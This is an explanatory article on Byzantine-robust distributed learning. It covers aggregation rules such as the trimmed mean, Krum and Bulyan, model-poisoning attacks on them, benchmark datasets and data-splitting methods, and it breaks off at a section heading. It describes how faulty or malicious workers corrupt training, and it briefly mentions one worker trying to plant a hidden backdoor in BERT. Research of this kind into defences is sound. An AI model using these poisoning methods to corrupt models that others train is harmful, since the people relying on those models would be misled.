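# How Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning Is Tested on Real Datasets

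## What is a Byzantine worker, and how does an aggregation rule resist one?

Distributed learning trains a single machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, holds part of the training data and computes an update, a vector that describes how the model should change to fit that part better. A server combines the updates and sends back a new model. Companies train this way inside data centres, where one machine would be too slow, and across phones, banks or hospitals, where privacy rules keep the data with its owner. In both settings, the server cannot check the data or the computation behind an update. Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train a good model when some updates are wrong in ways that nobody can predict. Most of its methods change only the formula the server uses to combine the updates.

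### One round of training

A model is a vector w of d numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly it fits the data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps the opposite way. With n workers, a round begins when the server sends out w. Worker i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own examples and returns it, and the server takes the step

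w ← w − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

This is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the name and weighted each gradient by the worker's share of all the examples, so that the result equals the gradient over the pooled data. Each worker could instead take the step itself and return the resulting model, since averaging those models gives the same answer. Workers that return models can also take more than one step first. In FedAvg, short for federated averaging, the server draws a fraction of the workers each round, and each makes several passes over its own data in small batches before returning its model. A worker with 600 examples, five passes and batches of 50 takes 60 steps.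 The server then averages the returned models, or equivalently adds the average change to the old model. FedSGD is the special case of one pass with the whole local dataset as a single batch.

In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, the extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters for phones on slow connections. It also gives honest workers with different data more time to drift apart before the server sees their updates, which can cause problems for any rule that evaluates updates by their distance from one another. The paper did not cover workers that fail to respond or that send corrupted updates.

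### Byzantine faults

The word "Byzantine" comes from an allegory that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some of them are traitors, and a traitor may tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. Engineers adopted the name for the most general class of failure in a distributed system, in which a faulty component may keep running and send any message, including one that looks normal. The fault may be deliberate or accidental.

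Without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if there are more than three times as many generals as traitors. Distributed learning can tolerate a larger fraction of Byzantine workers because it usually assumes a reliable server. Each worker sends one vector to that server, so it can't send conflicting messages to different recipients. Distributed learning still needs an honest majority. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that if f of the n workers are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a good model in general once f reaches n/2.

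The faults themselves are a mixed lot. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, add biases in the way data reaches the machines. Corrupted local data and deliberate sabotage complete the list. One assumption covers all of them: up to f workers may send any vector they like. (If a worker sends nothing, the server of Blanchard and colleagues counts it as the zero vector.)

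Proofs assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers collude and see every honest update before choosing their own. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system but cannot alter the server, impersonate other workers or delay their messages. Proofs also usually assume that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. This assumption matters because, according to *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), convergence to the optimum is impossible if a different set of workers may turn Byzantine in every round.

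### Why the average fails

Suppose the server averages n updates x₁, …, xₙ, and an attacker who controls the last worker wants the average to equal some vector U. Setting (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n equal to U and solving for xₙ gives

xₙ = nU − (x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁).

When the worker sends this vector, the server's average is exactly U. One attacker among a thousand controls the average as completely as one among four, but has to send a longer vector. Blanchard and colleagues proved the result for every linear combination with non-zero weights, so FedAvg's weighting by number of examples does not prevent the attack. An attacker who cannot see the other updates cannot set the average exactly, but can still send a vector long enough to outweigh them.

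*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for testing robust rules, gives an example with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose mean is (4, 5, 6). A fourth worker can reverse the direction of training by sending (−28, −35, −42), which changes the average to (−4, −5, −6).

A vector of that size would be easy to spot, but discarding the longest updates is not a sufficient defense. Yin and colleagues found that a few Byzantine workers can still cause a significant loss of performance by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

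### The aggregation rules

For single numbers, statistics has long had a robust substitute for the mean, the median. Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that carry this idea over to vectors one coordinate at a time. The coordinate-wise median has as its k-th entry

F[k] = median(x₁[k], …, xₙ[k]).

The trimmed mean sorts the n values in each coordinate, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the n − 2f that remain. Both rules need n ≥ 2f + 1. Every value the trimmed mean keeps lies between honest values. If a kept value is Byzantine, there are at most f − 1 other Byzantine values, so the f values dropped above it include at least one honest value, and so do the f dropped below it.

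Even with a robust aggregation rule, Byzantine workers cause some error that adding more workers cannot remove. Suppose n workers each hold N examples from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the workers is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with one minimum), no algorithm can bring the error below the order of α/√N + 1/√(nN), and adding workers shrinks only the second term. The trimmed mean reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors, while the bound for the median has an additional term of order 1/N.

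The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates:

F = the v that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖.

The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to the submitted updates. Minimizing squared distances would give the ordinary mean, but without the square, a distant update pulls on v no harder than a near one, and the rule withstands any minority of Byzantine workers (n ≥ 2f + 1). It has no simple closed form, so programs approximate it. Karimireddy and colleagues list it as RFA, for robust federated averaging. The "GeoMed" of El Mhamdi and colleagues is a different rule, the medoid, which selects the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others.

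Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, also selects a submitted update. The obvious way to do this is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the rest, but two colluding workers can defeat that. One sends a remote vector, which drags the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends the new centre and wins. Searching for the tightest cluster of n − f updates would be safer, and hopelessly slow: with 57 workers and f = 27, El Mhamdi and colleagues reckon, checking a billion clusters a second would take more than five months for a single aggregation. Krum is the compromise. Each update gets the score

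s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ,

and the server uses the update with the lowest score. The condition is n ≥ 2f + 3. It ensures that among the neighbours of any update at least one is honest, which ties even a Byzantine winner to the honest cluster. The cost grows with the square of n, because the server compares every pair.

Since Krum discards every update but one, most practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, which scores the updates once and averages the m with the lowest scores. The 2017 paper analysed a slower version that selects one update, removes it and repeats, and that needs n − m > 2f + 2. The one-pass version had no proof of robustness for almost nine years, until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proved it robust for every n > 2f and every m up to n − f. That proof uses a score that counts one more neighbour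 than the original, so the usual condition n ≥ 2f + 3 still applies to Krum and Multi-Krum as most papers define them.

Bulyan addresses a weakness common to distance-based rules. In a model with d parameters, where d can be in the millions, honest updates differ slightly in every coordinate, and together these differences make a large distance. A Byzantine worker can concentrate that whole distance in one coordinate, shifting it by order √d, while its update still looks as close to the others as an honest one. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update to a selection, until the selection holds n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway to order 1/√d. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so that the selection has a clear honest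 majority and at least three values remain to average. Tolerating four Byzantine workers takes at least nine workers in total under the median, eleven under Krum and nineteen under Bulyan.

Centered clipping, the proposal of Karimireddy and colleagues, discards nobody. The server starts from a guess v, typically the previous round's result, and shortens every update that lies farther than a radius τ from it:

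v ← v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

The rule may repeat the step a few times. No worker can move v by more than τ/n in one step, whatever it sends, and the computation grows only in proportion to n. The formula sets no minimum on n, but a majority of the workers must still be honest. The rule's weak point is that somebody has to choose τ. If the radius is too small, it also cuts off honest updates, and if it is too large, an attacker can move v further.

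### Steps before aggregation

Bucketing is one of two procedures that prepare the updates before any of these rules is applied. It randomly sorts the updates into small groups and passes each group's average to the aggregation rule. The averages of honest groups vary less than single updates do, but one Byzantine worker corrupts the average of its whole group.

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. Allouah and colleagues designed it as a deterministic alternative to bucketing, whose random shuffling can turn out badly in a given round.

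With worker momentum, each honest worker sends the running average mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gₜ instead of its latest gradient gₜ, often with β = 0.9. Averaging cancels much of the random noise in honest updates, which exposes a small push that an attacker repeats in the same direction every round. The case for momentum rests on a theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues, which shows that if the server ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, an attacker can hide such pushes in the noise and cause an error that remains however long training lasts. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this defect when workers send plain gradients.

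### A worked example

In the example from González and colleagues, the fourth worker sends the mean of the three honest updates with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The first coordinates the server receives are −4, 1, 4 and 7. With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and averages the remaining 1 and 4 to get 2.5. The other two coordinates work the same way, and the library prints (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). A plain average would return (2, 2.5, 3). The honest mean is (4, 5, 6), so the trimmed mean is closer than the plain average but still off by 1.5 in every coordinate.

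The difference between the two rules looks small because the attack is mild. If the fourth worker sends (−28, −35, −42) instead, the average becomes (−4, −5, −6), while the trimmed mean stays at (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). No value the attacker sends can move the first coordinate of the trimmed mean outside the range from 2.5 to 5.5. A robust rule limits the harm but does not remove it, and part of the remaining error comes from the defence, which in the original attack discarded the honest 7 along with the false −4. Krum has no guarantee in this example because it needs five workers to tolerate one Byzantine worker, and there are only four.

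### What a guarantee leaves open

The range from 2.5 to 5.5 depends on the honest values 1, 4 and 7. Had they been 3.9, 4 and 4.1, the attacker could have shifted the result by no more than 0.05. Allouah and colleagues built this dependence into a definition. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and for every subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ · spread(S),

where mean(S) is the average of the vectors in S and spread(S) is their average squared distance from it. S stands for the honest workers, and the inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know who they are. In the worked example the honest spread is 18 and the squared error of the trimmed mean is 6.75, a ratio of 0.375. For the plain average the ratio is 1.07 under the sign-reversed update and 17.1 under (−28, −35, −42), and it grows without limit as the attacker sends longer vectors,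 so the average has no finite κ.

No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of that limit when n is well above 2f. Krum and the two medians do not, because their κ stays near a constant even when f is a tiny share of n. Karimireddy and colleagues show why with an example in which an odd number of honest workers report +1 or −1 at random. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median must return either +1 or −1, even with no attacker present.

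From κ follows a bound on training as a whole. With full gradients and a suitable learning rate, Allouah and colleagues show that after T rounds the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient, which is zero at a minimum, is at most

4κG² + 4L·Δ/T.

Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and G² is an upper bound on the spread of the honest workers' gradients. The second term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the first does not. When workers compute gradients on random batches, batch noise adds further terms.

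The bound G has to hold at every parameter vector the training might visit, and its size depends on how much the data differs from one hospital or phone to the next. It cannot be derived from the aggregation rule, so researchers have to measure it by dividing real data among workers. The older guarantee for Krum also depends on a condition that has to be checked on data. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be more than 9.7 times as long as the standard deviation of a worker's estimate. Larger batches help to meet that condition, but it must eventually fail near a minimum, where the gradient shrinks towards zero.

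The loss of a neural network also has many flat places, where the gradient is small, and at some of them the model is inaccurate. El Mhamdi and colleagues exploited this in their attack. Training converged, as the theorems guaranteed, but to models that performed badly.

The bounds can also be too loose to rank the rules. For 17 workers and f = 4, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues place the best possible κ of Krum between 1.6 and 8.4, and that of Multi-Krum with m = 13 between 1.8 and 5.3. Because these ranges overlap, the preference for Multi-Krum rests on experiments. For NNM, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns κ into at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which for the same 17 workers is 2.5(κ + 1). This bound is larger than κ itself, so it proves no improvement at this size. Yet when they trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, f = 4 and very unevenly divided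 data, NNM raised the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy across five attacks from 27% to 79%.

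## Which real datasets are used, and what does each test?

The handwritten digits in that experiment come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images that machine learning students have practised on since 1998. Researchers have tested most Byzantine-robust methods on it, and have since added photographs, phone-sensor readings, shopping records, hospital data and text. Even with the same rule, attack and share of Byzantine workers, a model can lose less than one point of accuracy on one dataset and fifty on another.

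The table lists the main datasets. Most of its models and worker counts come from three works: *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a critical survey of how researchers test defences; *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence and tests it on six datasets; and *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which describes software for simulating attacks. A dataset has a natural split if it records which person or institution each example came from, so each source can be treated as a worker. Without that record, researchers must divide the data artificially.

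| Dataset | Size | Task | Usual model | Workers in tests | Natural split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images | 10 handwritten digits | small convolutional network | 17 to 100 | no |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 grey images | 10 kinds of clothing | small convolutional network | 100 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | ResNet-18 or ResNet-20 | 10 to 100 | no |
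| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 colour images | 100 kinds of object | ResNet-56 | 10 | no |
| FEMNIST | 671,585 grey images | 62 letters and digits | small convolutional network | 10, or 300 of 3,400 writers | by writer |
| CelebA | about 200,000 portraits | smiling or not | small convolutional network | 20 | by celebrity |
| HAR | 10,299 sensor records, 561 features | 6 physical activities | logistic regression | 30 | by person |
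| Purchase | 197,324 shopping records, 600 features | 100 categories | network with one hidden layer | 40 | no |
| Spambase | 4,601 emails, 57 features | spam or not | logistic regression or small network | 5 to 20 | no |
| a9a (LIBSVM) | 32,561 census records, 123 features | high income or not | logistic regression | 5 to 20 | no |
| FLamby | seven medical sets, from 96 scans to 23,247 images | diagnosis, survival, outlining of organs | from logistic regression to deep networks | 2 to 6 | by hospital or scanner |
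| Shakespeare | over 4 million characters | next character | LSTM | 10, out of over 1,000 roles | by speaking role |
| StackOverflow | 135.8 million examples | next word, or tag | LSTM | 50 per round, out of 342,477 users | by user |
| 20News | about 20,000 posts | 20 topics | BERT | 10 | no |
| PubMedQA | 212,269 questions | biomedical question answering | Pythia-1B | 7 | no |

A convolutional network is the standard small network for images, and a ResNet is a much deeper version. Logistic regression is a linear model with no hidden layers. An LSTM is a network that processes text one piece at a time. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and Pythia-1B is an open language model with about a billion parameters. LIBSVM is a software library whose website offers small standard datasets.

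### How often researchers use each set

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences, dated 2016 to 2023, and recorded six things about each: the datasets, how the authors divided them, the training algorithm (FedSGD or FedAvg), the setting (a few institutions or many devices), the attacks, and whether the authors reported accuracy for individual workers or only overall. They call the papers top-tier, although their reference list gives several only as preprints. They then picked three defences that work in different ways and reran them under varied conditions to see how much each choice can change the result.

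The survey's 30% figure for MNIST needs correcting. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but in the appendix's list of datasets for each paper, only 6 of the 50 (12%) do. According to the main text, MNIST makes up 30% of the works, but 35 of the 50 (70%) use it. The figure may be MNIST's share of all dataset uses, since it accounts for 27% of the about 130 uses across the 50 papers.

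By the same count, CIFAR-10 appears in 28 papers, Fashion-MNIST in 17 and FEMNIST in 13. Three papers use CIFAR-100 and three use LIBSVM-style tabular datasets. Purchase, HAR and Spambase appear in two papers each, and CelebA, Shakespeare and 20News in one each. None of the 50 papers uses StackOverflow, FLamby or PubMedQA.

The criticism that Khan and colleagues base on these numbers is partly fair. Of the 50 papers, 48 include images, and only about a quarter use FEMNIST, the one common image set that comes grouped by real source. But they go too far in describing an exclusive reliance on image classification, since at least eight papers include text and two use no images. Of the 35 papers that use MNIST, 21 also report results on CIFAR-10, which is harder.

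### Images

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes with equal or nearly equal numbers of images, so a researcher can swap one for another with little extra work. They differ in difficulty. With plain averaging and no attack, Fang and colleagues measured error rates of 5% on MNIST, 18% on Fashion-MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, where they used a far larger network. With any of the three, a researcher can choose how much the workers' data differ, and so test an aggregation rule at several degrees of heterogeneity on the same images.

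Data from real sources differs in ways that artificial divisions of MNIST or CIFAR-10 usually leave out. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes label skew from domain skew. Under label skew, workers hold the classes in different proportions, as when hospitals specialise in different diseases. Under domain skew, the same class looks different from one worker to the next. The artificial divisions usually imitate only label skew. In MNIST, for example, a worker may receive mostly sevens, but they come from the same pool as every other worker's sevens.

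FEMNIST has both kinds of skew. Its 3,400 writers average just under 200 images each, or about three for each of the 62 characters, and each writer has distinct handwriting. An honest worker can therefore send an unusual update because its data is unusual, and a robust rule has to distinguish that update from an attack. However, FEMNIST is harder than MNIST in several ways at once. It has more classes, less data per worker, unequal amounts of data and real differences in style, so when a rule fails on it, the test alone isn't enough to identify which of these caused the failure.

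CIFAR-100 is harder because it has only 500 training images per class. If 100 workers shared them equally, each would hold five images of a given class, and updates computed from so little data vary a good deal even without any skew. The CelebA task is a yes-or-no question, so its results need careful interpretation because a model that guesses is right half the time.

### Sensors, tables and hospitals

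HAR (human activity recognition) contains smartphone readings from 30 people during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Tests can assign each person's data to a separate worker, so the simulation splits the data as it was split in reality. Fang and colleagues train on 75% of each person's data and test on the rest, so they don't measure accuracy on new people. The model is also tiny, with about 3,400 weights for 561 features and six classes.

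Purchase has 100 categories of very unequal size. Because it is not an image dataset, it is a useful check that a rule also works on other kinds of data. Fang and colleagues treat it as naturally heterogeneous and add no artificial skew, but they don't match the 40 workers to real shops or shoppers.

Spambase and a9a appear mainly in optimisation papers, which use them to check theorems. The logistic regression loss has no local minima that aren't global, and an ordinary computer can find its lowest value in advance. A researcher can then measure how far from the optimum a run under attack ends and compare that gap with the proven bound, which nobody can do for a deep network. But these models have only about 60 and 120 parameters. Bulyan guards against a hidden shift that grows as √d, where d is the number of parameters. This factor is about 8 on Spambase and about 1,000 in a network with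 a million parameters. The attack is therefore much weaker on the small datasets, which can make an aggregation rule look safe.

FLamby, which Jean Ogier du Terrail and colleagues published in 2022, is a collection of medical datasets that keeps each contributing centre's data separate. Of the sets in the table, it is the closest to the hospital federations that motivate many papers on the subject. But its datasets provide only two to six workers each. With six hospitals, the trimmed mean can tolerate two Byzantine workers and Krum can tolerate one. Bulyan cannot tolerate any, since it needs at least seven workers to tolerate one.

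### Text

Shakespeare is naturally split by character in a play, and StackOverflow by user of a website for programmers. StackOverflow is the only dataset in the table with hundreds of thousands of sources, so researchers can use it to examine what share of a very large population an attacker could plausibly control.

Results on text can differ from results on images. In the default test of Han and colleagues, ten workers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 while one of them sent random values, and Multi-Krum, set to keep five of the ten updates, cancelled most of the damage. With the same attack on Shakespeare, Multi-Krum failed and the model's accuracy stopped improving. On FEMNIST, the defence that failed was FoolsGold, which gives less weight to workers whose updates resemble one another. Han and colleagues suggest that both methods discarded or gave little weight to honest updates that the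 model needed in its first rounds. If so, the defences caused part of the harm, which a test on CIFAR-10 alone would not have shown.

Han and colleagues also ran two tests with larger language models. In the first, ten workers trained BERT on 20News, with one Byzantine worker trying to plant a hidden wrong behaviour in the model. In the second, seven workers trained Pythia-1B on PubMedQA, also with one Byzantine worker. Multi-Krum reduced the harm in both. These tests are mainly informative about the computing resources that defences need. Han and colleagues left out defences such as FoolsGold that keep updates from earlier rounds, because storing them for models this large takes too much memory. The tests can't be used to rank defences, because each model was tested with only one defence and one attack.

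Pythia-1B was evaluated by its loss on test questions, which indicates little about how the model behaves in use. This problem extends beyond Byzantine tests. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) finds that benchmarks for federated training measure system performance and give limited insight into bias, safety or factual reliability.

### The trimmed mean on four datasets

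To test how much the dataset matters, Khan and colleagues trained models with the trimmed mean on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with and without an attack. They used 100 workers for the first three datasets and 300 real writers for FEMNIST, and made 20% of the workers Byzantine. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and all honest updates, and pushed each coordinate of the model against the direction of the honest average. Khan and colleagues call this attack Stat-Opt, and the version aimed at the trimmed mean is called the Trim attack in other papers.

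Under FedAvg, the model for MNIST lost less than one point of accuracy. The other three lost much more, up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. In a related experiment on FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 82% to 66%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 5 to 27 points, depending on how the data was divided. Someone who saw only the MNIST result would conclude that the trimmed mean stops this attack.

Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust", but the small loss of accuracy they report on it depends on fast training. They give the loss as less than one point in one passage and two points in another, where the same attack takes an MNIST model trained with FedAvg from 98% to 96%. That model needed 50 rounds of training. An earlier study, which they cite, trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and there Stat-Opt lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues explain that fast training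 leaves the attacker fewer rounds in which to do harm. Speed can't be the only factor, however, since the other three datasets suffered under FedAvg too.

Fang and colleagues found similar results in their experiments. They also made 20% of the workers Byzantine, and on MNIST they also used 100 workers, but they trained for 2,000 rounds with a very small learning rate. The table gives the error rate of the trimmed mean on six datasets. Besides the Trim attack, it includes Min-Max, in which the attacker keeps its updates no farther from any honest update than the largest distance between two honest updates.

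| Dataset | No attack | Trim attack | Min-Max attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 27% | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 47% | 24% |
| HAR | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Purchase | 21% | 47% | 40% |
| CelebA | 31% | 48% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 79% | 25% |

Here the Trim attack lowers accuracy on MNIST by 21 points, slightly more than on HAR and a little less than on Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. CIFAR-10 again has the largest loss by a wide margin. Losses in points are hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. CelebA has the smallest loss, at 17 points, but its task is a yes-or-no question, so its 48% error rate under attack is little better than random guessing.

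The order of the datasets changes again under the Min-Max attack. MNIST loses 13 points, while CIFAR-10, the most fragile dataset under the Trim attack, loses none. A harder dataset is therefore not a harder test under every attack, and reporting only Min-Max on CIFAR-10 would be as misleading as reporting only Stat-Opt on a quickly trained MNIST model.

### Why an easy task protects a model

Khan and colleagues explain this by how much the honest updates differ. On an easy task with similar data, all honest workers compute nearly the same update, so the attacker can shift the trimmed mean only slightly, as in the earlier example with honest values of 3.9, 4 and 4.1. On a hard task with varied data, the honest updates are spread widely enough that a harmful one can fall among them.

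A second reason is that a network can classify nearly all MNIST digits correctly with many parameter settings, so a modest push in a wrong direction often leads to another setting that works. On CIFAR-10, good settings are harder to reach, and the same push lowers accuracy more.

Khan and colleagues don't report the distances between updates that could confirm the first explanation directly, but two results support it. When they made the workers' data less alike, keeping Fashion-MNIST and the attack the same, the loss under the trimmed mean grew from 8 points to 27. Fang and colleagues reduced the spread of the updates at the server with their defence, FoundationFL, which picks one of the received updates and adds copies of it, half as many as there are workers, before taking the median or the trimmed mean. On MNIST under the Trim attack, this cut the average variance of the updates from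 3.39 to 0.41, and the error of the median fell from 23% to 5%. However, adding 50 copies to make 150 vectors also lowers the Byzantine share from 20% to 13%, so the smaller spread may not explain all of the improvement.

### A detector that fails on FEMNIST

The same mechanism should matter even more for a defence that tries to identify the Byzantine workers, such as FLDetector (2022), one of the three defences that Khan and colleagues reran. The server predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and from how the model has changed since. A worker's suspicion score is the distance between the predicted and actual updates, averaged over several rounds. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server treats the workers in the higher-scoring group as malicious, removes them and restarts training.

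Khan and colleagues tested the detection method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, making the tasks a little harder by disturbing either the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every Byzantine worker and no honest ones. On FEMNIST, it flagged no workers at all, so it missed every Byzantine one. The results were the same under FedSGD and FedAvg, and for both kinds of disturbance.

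FLDetector's all-or-nothing result fits the way the method works. It needs a visible gap between two groups of scores, and there is no gap when honest writers differ from their predictions as much as the attackers do. The test cannot show which feature of FEMNIST closes the gap, because FEMNIST differs from MNIST in its classes, its writers and the number of workers. The perfect score on MNIST did not hold against an attack that Khan and colleagues designed specifically against FLDetector. Most or all of the Byzantine workers escaped detection in that test.

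FedRecover, another of the three, repairs a model after an attack by estimating what honest training would have produced. Its performance declines more gradually across datasets. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% back to 91%, one point below the original model. It ended 2.5 points below the original on Fashion-MNIST, 11 on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

### The case for MNIST

MNIST is still useful because experiments on it take little compute. The network that Fang and colleagues train on it has a few hundred thousand parameters at most, against about 11 million in the ResNet-18 they use for CIFAR-10, and a simulation has to compute and compare a vector of that length for every worker in every round. The small network let them run a series of experiments that few groups have the compute to repeat on a large model. They varied the share of Byzantine workers from 0% to 50%, the number of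 workers from 50 to 300, and the degree of heterogeneity. They also tested a second network, rounds in which only 30% of the workers take part, and a run with 1,000 workers.

Small datasets are also useful outside simulations. Han and colleagues ran an attack on 70 real devices spread over a network. The devices had no graphics processor and unreliable connections, and some had less than 500 megabytes of free storage, so the team used logistic regression on MNIST. Seven of the devices sent random values in each round, and Multi-Krum reduced the damage.

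MNIST is also useful for ruling out defences that fail even on an easy dataset. In tests by Fang and colleagues, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error on MNIST from 10% to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten digits. They also tested a variant of the trimmed mean in which the server adds random vectors with the same mean and variance as the updates it has received. When the Byzantine workers sent large random values, this variant's error on MNIST rose from 5% to 91%, while the ordinary trimmed mean's error was 6% under the same attack.

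A good result on MNIST is less informative than a bad one. FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had an error of 5% on MNIST both without an attack and under each of the seven attacks in the main comparison, so these results don't show which attacks are stronger. On Purchase, the same defence's error rose from 17% without an attack to as much as 22% under attack.

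## How is the data divided among workers?

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each come as one pool of images, so the researcher must decide which worker gets which image. This choice determines how much the honest workers' data differ, and it can change a rule's accuracy as much as the attack does. About half of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used the easiest option, a random division that gives all workers similar data.

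### Dividing a dataset step by step

To divide the data randomly, the researcher shuffles the training images and splits them equally among the workers. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and 100 workers, each worker gets 600 images, about 60 of each digit. The data is then IID, and honest workers' updates differ only by chance.

Sorting by label is the opposite extreme. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, sort the images by digit, cut the sorted list into as many equal pieces as there are honest workers, and shuffle each piece. With ten honest workers, each holds almost only images of a single digit. The Byzantine workers can use the whole training set, so no images are taken from the honest workers. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues used a milder version, cutting the sorted images into 200 pieces of 300 images and giving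 each of 100 workers two pieces, so most workers held images of two digits.

In a γ-similarity division, the researcher assigns a fraction γ of the images at random and divides the rest by sorted label, so γ = 1 is IID and γ = 0 is fully sorted. With ten workers and γ = 0.5, an MNIST worker holds about 3,000 random images and 3,000 of one digit, which makes that digit 55% of its data. For any given model, each honest gradient lies 1 − γ times as far from the honest average as it would under full sorting, so the variance is (1 − γ)² times as large, or a quarter at γ = 0.5. The software library of González and colleagues offers this method along with IID and Dirichlet divisions.

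The group-bias method comes from a 2020 paper on attacks by Fang and other co-authors. It sorts the workers into as many groups as there are classes. An image of class i goes to group i with probability b, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. Within the group, it goes to a random worker. With ten classes, b = 0.1 gives IID data. At b = 0.9, with 100 workers and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each worker gets about 450 images of its main class and five or six of each other class. (Khan and colleagues give each other group a share of b/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This must be a slip, because the shares would then add up to 2b. The correct share is (1 − b)/(C − 1).)

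A natural split, such as FEMNIST's division by writer, needs no formula, but researchers can't vary its heterogeneity to find the point at which a rule begins to fail.

### A Dirichlet draw

The Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to one, and its parameter α controls how even they are. To choose the class shares for one worker, a program draws one number per class from a gamma distribution with shape α. These numbers are positive and average α. The program then divides each number by the sum of all of them and fills the worker's dataset in those proportions.

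The table shows two draws for a worker with 600 images in ten classes, one at a high α and one at a low α. Both draws start from the same ten random numbers, so only α differs.

| Class | Number drawn, α = 10 | Images | Number drawn, α = 0.1 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 60 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 34 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 82 | 0.307 | 156 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 48 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.1 | 69 | 0.046 | 24 |
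| 5 | 9.6 | 55 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 40 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 7 | 13.1 | 74 | 0.118 | 60 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 46 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 9 | 16.2 | 92 | 0.701 | 357 |

At α = 10, the numbers add up to about 105.6, so class 9 gets 16.2/105.6, or 15% of the images, and every class is present. At α = 0.1, most of the numbers are close to zero and they add up to about 1.18. Class 9 gets 59% of the images, and five classes are missing. The next worker's numbers are drawn afresh, so its most common classes will probably be different.

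In another common version, the program draws one share per worker for each class and divides the images of that class accordingly. Workers then differ in how much data they hold as well as in its mix of classes. Two papers that report the same α may therefore have run different tests. Heterogeneity increases with b but decreases with α.

Khan and colleagues compared the two artificial methods, Dirichlet and group bias, on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers. Under Dirichlet, the workers' datasets varied widely in size and in the number of classes, as they do in real collections such as FEMNIST. Under group bias, every worker had about 500 images, and all workers had all ten classes except at b = 0.9. They conclude that Dirichlet is more realistic, but their evidence concerns only labels and the amount of data per worker.

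### Why uneven data weakens robust rules

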